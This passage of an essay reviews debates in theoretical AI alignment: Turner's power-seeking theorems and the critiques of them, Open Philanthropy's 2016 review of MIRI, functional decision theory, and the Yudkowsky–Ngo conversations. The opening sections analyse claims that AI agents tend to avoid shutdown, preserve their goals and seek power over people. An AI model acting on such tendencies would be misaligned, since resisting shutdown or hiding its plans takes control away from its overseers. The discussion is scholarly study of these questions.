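Applying the theorems to trained systems assumes, among other things, that training produces a near-optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that agents in most real tasks can't observe everything relevant. A 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, requires neither optimality nor full observability. It covers any decision procedure that is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect it towards a different outcome. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in 2023.

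Even without the assumption that agents are optimal, the argument still relies on counting reward functions. A game might last up to a million steps and reward the agent only for quitting at one particular step. Near the beginning, nearly all the possible reward functions favour carrying on. But an engineer can still train an agent to quit at step 436, despite the large number of other reward functions.

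So the prediction also depends on whether real goals resemble a random draw in which every rearrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If every state includes a log of the agent's past actions, a machine whose actions no longer affect anything else can still pass through as many different states as one that is running normally. With independent rewards on those states, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, even though nothing outside the log has changed.

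The last assumption is that power in the paper's sense means power over people. Someone who saves money or learns Spanish can achieve more goals than before without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why this happens.

### Turner's warnings about the result

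The paper's conclusion states that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The accompanying post made the bolder claim that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and has a shutdown state. Turner soon had to soften some of the post's language. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he explained that one relationship he had shown was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

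Some forum readers worried that people would cite the paper as a formal proof of a central argument for AI risk. One critic thought the main theorems were so complicated that very few people understood which environments they applied to.

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of his own post. He still thought the post was beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but also "practically irrelevant to alignment". He no longer expected trained systems to pursue their reward, so he thought a theorem about agents that maximize their reward functions had little bearing on trained networks. He expected the post to damage the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed this point.

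Other researchers thought Turner had gone too far. One commenter on his later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argued that engineers design reinforcement learning to maximize reward, so the ideal case is still informative. If an AI would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, it would be strange to rely on flaws in training to make it safe. The commenter compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations of its orbit contain errors. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by Turner's point, but it doesn't show that the prediction is right, since imperfect training could produce an agent with different goals that are dangerous for other reasons or not dangerous at all.

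The same discussion turned to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves using a trained network. A critic said that such a program clearly optimizes for reward, because with enough search it converges on the best play as measured by the true reward. Turner disagreed, and added that the critic might be using "reward as optimization target" in a different sense. Both men knew the mathematical definition of a reward function, but that definition doesn't specify what a trained system would have to be like for reward to count as its target.

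### What philosophers found

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it, which Bostrom had put in one sentence. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Agents that do pursue power may also want only a limited amount. Most people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world. The second claim is therefore too weak for the argument about catastrophe, which requires agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control.

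Thorstad then argues that Turner's theorem doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower people. The theorem suggests that agents will avoid being switched off, which explains only why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying. The argument is mostly right, though a machine that prevents its designers from switching it off has already taken one important decision away from them, whatever its goal.

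In his next objection, he supposes that the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the example above, A could become a Dreamland with nine end states. Going left would then lead to nine of the twelve end states and be optimal for nine twelfths of reward functions. The same theorem that predicted that three quarters of agents would avoid A now predicts that three quarters will go there. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it's wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states was a poor guide to what agents want. The second answer is more plausible, which suggests that the theorem's predictions about agents depend heavily on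 treating the rewards of similar states as unrelated.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent from the rearranged reward functions. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or to rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values he assigns to these four options were shuffled at random, a crime would come out best three times in four. Nobody concludes that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. He thinks that a superintelligent machine trained on reasonable but imperfect data would likewise learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

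That conclusion needs its own bridge assumption, and Thorstad's evidence for that assumption is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But people who worry about power-seeking also expect a capable model to produce the right answer, and Thorstad himself points out that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

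J. Dmitri Gallow redid some of the counting with different tools. He wrote a draft on the subject in the same Center for AI Safety fellowship in which Thornley wrote about coherence theorems. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices decision theory would then favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom had predicted. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering people might not help with this, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

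The result about keeping one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If an agent drops a goal at noon, it can pursue that goal properly all morning and has no reason to pursue it in the afternoon, so it never neglects a goal it has. This seems right about what counts as irrational. But an agent that judges its plans by its present goal could still spend the morning making sure the change never happens, and alignment researchers worry about that behaviour whether or not rationality demands it.

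Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney builds a more abstract decision-theoretic account of power and concludes that the convergence claim contains "at least an element of truth". The claim may still be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether more money or more computers would give an AI more power may depend on what it wants to do with them.

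Some people use "instrumental convergence" for another claim, that most plans for achieving something extremely difficult would be dangerous to humans. This differs from Turner's theorem, which is about most goals rather than most plans. Predicting an AI's behaviour from the claim about plans also requires an assumption about how the AI chooses among them, since a system that avoids harmful plans could reject the dangerous ones and keep looking, or give up.

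### Whether the formal version was progress

The mathematics did improve the argument. Turner and his co-authors found that high-power moves aren't always the best ones, and that they didn't need to assume rewards were identically distributed. Both points would have been hard to see in prose. Philosophers from outside the forums could also say exactly where they thought a published definition of power fell short, while people in the 2019 thread had nothing so definite to criticize.

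But the main disagreement changed less than this suggests. LeCun had accepted Russell's coffee model but denied that people would give powerful machines such objectives. Seven years later, Thorstad accepts Turner's theorem but denies that training would assign values as a random shuffle would. His argument is far more careful, and he has the old lady and Dreamland to support it, but it is recognizably the objection that LeCun raised without a theorem. Both reject the assumption that links the formal model to real machines.

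Clear prose can also do some of what the mathematics did. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the case for concern as six premises in ordinary English. Readers can say which premise they reject, and Thorstad uses the list to show where instrumental convergence enters the argument.

Formalization also made the paper easier to misread, because its title uses "power" and "tend" in technical senses that most readers won't know. The NeurIPS referees accepted the title. A title that used the duller phrase "average optimal value" would have been much harder to mistake for a prediction about machines taking over.

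On balance this was progress, though limited. Researchers can now say which assumptions they disagree about, namely those about how training affects a system's goals. Another theorem that counts reward functions, however general, won't show which of these assumptions are right, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine which ones training makes likely.

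## What outside experts said when they reviewed the work

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked experts to read some of MIRI's technical work before deciding how much money to give MIRI. This came close to testing whether unfamiliar words and notation are what stop outsiders from accepting theoretical alignment research. If they are, capable outsiders who read the work closely should either fail to understand it or change their minds.

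### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to judge because MIRI worked outside universities on problems that often fitted no academic subfield. MIRI chose five recent results for the review, of which three were finished papers, one was a draft and one had not been written up. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The other concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what additional researchers might contribute.

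Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

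Both advisers and outsiders thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper as a clear exception. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought one with a supervisor would be much more productive. Most of them doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years. That judgement matters more now than it did in 2016, because deep learning has produced all the leading systems since.

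Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 because it wanted to reward MIRI for drawing early attention to the alignment problem and thought its own assessment might be wrong. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

### What the reviewers wrote about three papers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reports, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

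The paper they admired was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a formal logic that some proof-checking software uses. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system as strong as HOL can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust whatever an equally strong successor proves. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of increasingly strong assumptions about very large infinite sets. A system that assumes n + 1 such sets can trust the proofs of one that assumes n, and so on down.

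The outside reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected future AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb, using logic only where it helped, and doubted that a problem about theorem-provers would arise.

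"Inductive Coherence" (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) is about statements such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7". Standard probability theory gives this statement a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the axioms, but anyone who can't compute the digit should say about 1/10. The paper presents an algorithm whose estimates improve with time and eventually follow the rules of probability.

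One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct and the writing clear, but saw no reason to want the algorithm's particular properties. Its running time is doubly exponential, and a function that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already above 4 billion when n is 5. Anyone who stopped the algorithm early would not know how good its estimates were. An adviser based a safety objection on this, arguing that a system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, while a system that satisfies the theorem could be certain of wrong answers today as long as it would eventually correct them. The adviser also thought the paper was much better written than the average conference submission.

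Notation was a bigger problem in "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which deals with forecasting when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem needed, and so couldn't confirm the theorem, but suspected the proof could be fixed. The reviewer also complained that the paper rebuilt an existing framework with "unclear notation and definitions". Another outside expert thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

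Soares (2016), MIRI's director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He admitted that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since he and his colleagues weren't "natives to this subfield", and said that one of them had posted clarifications of the proof. The reviewer had also asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Soares pointed out that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single toss of a fair coin fixes the answers to a long run of questions, and nobody sees the answers until the run is over. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads gets credit for the whole run. The standard method then gives more weight to this forecaster, even though the next run depends on a new toss.

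A specialist missed the paper's answer to an obvious question. More familiar notation might have prevented this. An adviser found some of the notation and terminology non-standard but understood the results without much difficulty. The adviser also thought the results did little to solve the problem of logical uncertainty.

### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews, Soares estimated how likely outside reviewers were to call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

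| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive and very clear |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, but of doubtful interest |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and results that add little |
| "Optimal Predictors", the unfinished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

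Soares correctly predicted a lukewarm overall response and the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications. But he expected most readers not to understand the HOL paper, which got the best review, and said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He thought a game theory paper that wasn't reviewed had a better chance of impressing outsiders than any of the four that were.

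Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm verdicts are weak evidence about its progress, because they were likely either way. The reviewers' reasons are better evidence. One outside reviewer thought "Asymptotic Convergence" added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of that reviewer's report.

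Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in advance to judging the work by its difficulty. In an email that Soares appended to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem will think "Oh I could have thought of that." He suspected that when MIRI's proofs looked hard, MIRI was still confused about the subject. Open Philanthropy's form, however, asked how long it would take someone else to derive the results. Yudkowsky had a point, since simple ideas can be important, but simplicity doesn't prove importance, so MIRI still needed another way to show that its ideas mattered.

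### Whether the reviewers had misunderstood

Soares attributed most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to two beliefs, neither of which depends on MIRI's vocabulary. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

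One adviser wanted more research like double Q-learning. Q-learning is a popular way to train AI systems, but it makes them too optimistic about the situations they might reach, and double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that this was good work but thought other researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect.

The reviews also showed real misunderstandings, mostly about MIRI's motives. The HOL paper barely mentioned AI safety and "Inductive Coherence" didn't mention it at all, so the advisers had to infer why MIRI cared. One guessed that MIRI expected AI systems to rewrite themselves to fit a theory of ideal reasoning. Soares found that scenario plausible but said it wasn't one of his main concerns. He cared about logical uncertainty because choosing well requires working out the consequences of each possible action, and even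 an ideal reasoner wouldn't have time to deduce them all. When another adviser suggested that people might build "tool AIs" instead of agents, Soares suspected a miscommunication, because he thought the research applied to both.

Conversation didn't clear this up quickly. Soares later said that Dewey wrote a summary of MIRI's views midway through the review, which showed that he had understood many ideas quite differently from how Soares thought he had explained them. Soares blamed himself for not asking Dewey sooner to explain the ideas back to him. They had also spent time discussing which specific failure each research problem would prevent, although MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way.

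By 2017 Dewey could state MIRI's case well enough for Soares to call it a decent summary. In Dewey's version, people may be unable to correct a sufficiently advanced AI, even small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic, and designers will make many mistakes if they lack a satisfying account of reasoning and decision-making. Soares wanted to reword only the part about small mistakes, by which he meant choices that look minor early in the design process but make a system very hard to align later.

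Dewey still disagreed about the value of the research. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity while others did little alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical ideal of reasoning to fix or design a real AI system. He accepted that MIRI's isolation and writing style had put some researchers off, but didn't think this was the main reason for their lack of interest, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately.

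This exchange is better evidence of a substantive disagreement than the reviews are. Someone who had misunderstood MIRI learned to state its position in terms its director accepted, and remained unconvinced. But he was only one person, and he was deciding how to spend money rather than whether an idea was correct. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Longer study may have helped him see the value of the work, or people who see value in such work may be more likely to study it for years.

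At most two outsiders read any one paper. Their reviews showed that specialists could follow MIRI's mathematics and find errors in it, but not how computer scientists in general would react. Open Philanthropy didn't give the same reviewers comparable papers from another young field, so nobody knows whether they would have been equally unimpressed by those. The reviewers read technical papers, but theorists do much of their arguing in essays and forum threads, where invented terms may cause more trouble.

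Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. Reviewers who agreed to read the papers can't measure this effect, because the researchers it puts off never read them.

### Logical induction and the later grants

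The review treated "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as separate papers, but Soares considered them parts of one result. The algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations. For example, if two statements are known to be mutually exclusive, it won't give them a combined probability above 1. The algorithm in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared in π so far. Soares found neither very interesting alone, but he was surprised that the simple ways of getting each ability seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues arrived at logical induction by trying to combine the two abilities. It was the fifth result in the review, and only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it.

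Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Suppose the algorithm kept pricing statements like "the next unknown digit of π is 7" at 30 cents. A trader who noticed that about one digit in ten is a 7 could sell these shares repeatedly, receiving 30 cents for each and paying out 10 cents on average. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could also profit from prices that ignored logical relations, so the same condition makes the algorithm learn both statistical patterns and logical relations. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and MIRI intended it as an ideal that practical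 methods might approximate.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its main reason was that an expert in machine learning, who had an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, had read the logical induction paper and praised it highly. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It later added about $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

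The later grants do not necessarily show that the first reviewers were wrong, because logical induction was a stronger result than the papers most of them had read. The disagreement about relevance also remained. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike other work. One enthusiastic reader therefore had a large effect on MIRI's funding, which shows how much the result of such a small review can depend on who takes part.

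### Functional decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Dewey made an exception for MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy. He attributed its small following among philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication. Several philosophers have since explained why they reject it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a rule for cases in which other people or machines can predict an agent's choice. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

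Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action will cause. You can't change what is in the closed box now. If the probability that it contains the million is p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So, under this theory, you should take both.

In evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence. If you take only the closed box, the predictor probably expected this, so your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both boxes, they are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So under this theory, you should take only the closed box.

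Functional decision theory also leads to taking only the closed box, but for another reason. It treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has modelled, much as two calculators of the same design both show 12 for 7 + 5. If your procedure gave a different answer, the predictor's model of it would have done so too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. An agent should ask what would happen if its procedure gave each possible answer:

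EU(a) = Σ P(o, if the procedure's output were a) × U(o)

They argue that this gives better results than both older theories across a range of cases.

| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take the closed box | Take the closed box |
| The same problem, but you can see into both boxes | Take both | Take both | Take only the box meant for the million |
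| Smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| A driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you are safe | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Why a journal rejected the paper

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of his referee report on the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong, but said this wasn't why he had withheld approval, since the journal papers he reads rarely convince him.

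Schwarz objected mainly to how Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory. They sometimes asked what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box, and these questions can have different answers. Suppose you can see that the box meant for the million is empty. In ordinary English, if you took only that box, you would get nothing. But if the theory recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put the million there. Schwarz advised them to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to write only about what would happen if the theory recommended something different. This change of wording would have ended part of the dispute without changing what the theory recommends.

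Schwarz had other complaints that a referee in any field might make. The paper didn't mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. It treated standard examples as refutations of the older theories, although defenders of those theories had answered them. It also claimed that functional decision theory "outperforms" its rivals without settling how to measure performance. Schwarz believed the paper could have been published after several more rounds of revision, and denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

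Later events support him on this. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The abstract of a draft refers to "fatal counterexamples" to both older theories, while the published abstract has only "counterexamples". The paper's publication shows that philosophers could publish on the theory and argue about it in their own journals, but it doesn't mean that the referees accepted the theory.

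### Objections to the theory itself

Schwarz's most serious objection concerns the formula above. An agent's procedure is a mathematical function, and if it in fact outputs "take one box", then supposing that it outputs "take both" is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the closed box contains a million dollars and that it is empty. Unless the theory has a rule for deciding which consequences to keep, nobody can work out the probabilities in the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this as an open problem.

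In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raised a related problem about when two machines are running the same procedure. His example was a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning there, and different things if it has the same meaning. MacAskill argued that there is no physical fact about which reading is correct, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running your procedure. A commenter answered that the calculators match in every way that matters to the problem, which is enough. This works for a simple change of sign, but a general theory would have to specify which ways matter.

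Abram Demski, a decision theorist who has worked at MIRI, agreed that the missing definition was a serious problem. He said that "functional decision theory" was partly vague by design, because it was meant as an umbrella term for several theories. He also thought that the older theories would eventually face the same problem. Evidential decision theory, for example, has to cover the case of a computer that can deduce what it will do by reasoning about its own program. Logical induction helps a little, since it lets a machine give sensible probabilities to answers it hasn't yet ruled out, but so far Demski could use it only to define something closer to evidential decision theory.

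MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and would have left both boxes empty if she had expected you to take Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells you to take Left, even though you will burn to death.

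Demski defended that conclusion. Someone who decides in advance to take Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying and otherwise saves $100. Deciding on Right would be better only for someone who valued their life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared complaints about the bomb to those of a gambler who makes an excellent bet and loses. MacAskill thinks you should choose the best available outcome when you know exactly what each choice will bring. Critics pointed out that anyone who follows this principle will refuse to pay the driver once safe in town, so a driver who can predict this will leave them in the desert.

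Part of the argument about Bomb comes from details that MacAskill didn't specify. He says the predictor ran a simulation of you, but not whether the simulated person saw a bomb in Left. One commenter argued that if the simulated person saw no bomb, your seeing one shows the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and both sides can agree on taking Right. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation, and the disagreement remains.

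The discussion also corrected MacAskill's assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem. He had objected that a predictor might rely only on whether someone is Scottish or English, in which case the theory would usually recommend taking both boxes. Several defenders replied that taking both would then be correct, because changing your decision wouldn't change a prediction based on your nationality.

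### "Rational" acts and "rational" agents

MacAskill suspected that functional decision theory was "not playing the same game" as its rivals. Causal and evidential decision theory assess individual acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which procedure an agent should have. MacAskill proposed using causal decision theory to assess both acts and procedures. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes could then be the right act even if the right kind of person to be is someone who takes only one.

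Banning the word "rational" removes some of the dispute. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average than selfish agents who follow causal decision theory. Defenders of functional decision theory can accept that, once the predictor has filled the boxes, the two together contain $1,000 more than one alone. The two sides still disagree about which of these facts should guide the person who now has to choose. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. He thinks it would be insane to refuse merely because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. This looks like what Chalmers calls a bedrock dispute.

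Demski thought MacAskill's distinction did not undermine the main argument for functional decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory would often choose functional decision theory if it could pick a procedure for future problems of this kind, and an agent already following functional decision theory would keep it. He took this as a reason to prefer the theory that endorses itself. Schwarz would respond that the best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings and what it cares about. He would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about other people, so that it cooperates without needing a new theory.

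Forum discussion hasn't resolved this. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls some of his criticisms unfair and others wrong. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, reports that even philosophers sympathetic to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, think its members often make philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory, which would leave them worse off than other people. A reader on LessWrong replied that for any theory, someone could invent a world that punishes the people who accept it, so only "fair" problems should count. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same restriction but couldn't define it precisely. Demski thinks he can define it for a simple class of one-player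 games.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides may have different aims. If so, stating those aims separately could end some of the argument about which acts are rational. The theory would still lack a definition of subjunctive dependence, which it needs whether people use it to judge acts or to design agents.

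## What arranged debates and forecasting exercises changed

Dewey could state MIRI's case to Soares's satisfaction only after many hours of work and conversation. Others have arranged similar discussions with a moderator, a written record and sometimes forecasts before and after. If misunderstanding is the main reason people disagree about alignment, their views should move closer once they have had time to clear it up.

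### The 2008 debate and the 2021 conversations

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI could improve its own design and that the improved version could do the same, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Hanson doubted that AI would advance as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky later thought the debate had skewed his reasoning. He had concentrated on recursive self-improvement because it was his best answer to Hanson, whom the audience was taking very seriously. He had therefore overlooked the more mundane possibility that engineers could make AI much more capable just by using far more computing power. He also complained that people who summarize his views tend to mistake the point where an opponent got stuck for his central argument.

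He said this in one of the written conversations that MIRI hosted on the chat service Discord in late 2021. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, held the first of them, which Soares moderated. Christiano, Shah and several others joined later. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries that the others could comment on, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited.

### What a deep theory owes its critics

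Yudkowsky expects any AI powerful enough to save or destroy the world to be "consequentialist", meaning roughly that it chooses actions by predicting and weighing their outcomes. Ngo agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. But he doubted that abstractions like consequentialism or expected utility would fit real systems well enough to support confident forecasts, and he asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions had come from expected utility theory.

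Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory mostly predicts things people already know. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction, although no other theory of the mind specifically makes it. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it.

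Ngo replied that any theory can fit what everyone has already seen. He said people easily overrate an elegant theory that matches old data, which is why scientists ask for predictions in advance. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and people had already seen what both could do. He argued that anyone who refused to reason from them would rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks on with suitable caution. Ngo thought people were less lost than that, so the weaknesses of the theory behind Yudkowsky's pessimism mattered.

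They argued about this for most of an hour. Soares thought they were repeating themselves and partly talking past each other, and suggested that each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type. They moved on to another topic without doing the exercise, which would have shown whether they understood each other.

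*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces a public discussion in which Ngo and Yudkowsky tried again. Yudkowsky now suspected that Ngo was treating probability theory like Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory makes claims about the world, and astronomers used it to predict Neptune's existence. Yudkowsky thought probability theory was more like calculus, so people should ask whether a particular system resembles the mathematics, not whether the mathematics has impressive achievements. Ngo agreed to stop using the word "powerful". But he first wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was well defined enough to predict anything. Ngo didn't have the idea in his head as Yudkowsky did, so he would have preferred a full explanation. He had asked for predictions only as a second choice, to help him distinguish "crisp abstractions from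 evocative metaphors".

Dropping the word "powerful" removed part of the dispute, but Ngo still objected that consequentialism hadn't been defined. He was addressing the position Yudkowsky actually held, and he doubted it because it was vague. A formal account of consequentialism would have given him something to check, even if the two then disagreed about whether real systems fit it.

Yudkowsky instead recommended doing dozens of money-pump exercises. Judging by Thornley's 2023 argument, a student who did enough of them might have found an agent that had gaps in its preferences but couldn't be money-pumped.

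### Misreadings that they cleared up

Other misunderstandings lasted only about ten minutes. Yudkowsky had said people should hold their minds open for a "miracle". Ngo thought a miracle was an event of negligible probability, so he hadn't taken this as practical advice. Yudkowsky meant a lucky surprise that people should prepare for, and he put the chance of being saved by one below 10%, largely because people seemed unready to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed.

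Ngo and Yudkowsky also misunderstood each other when discussing a person who turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky had written that "you" can see honour as helping to steer towards a destination. Ngo thought "you" meant the honourable person, but Yudkowsky meant an outside observer.

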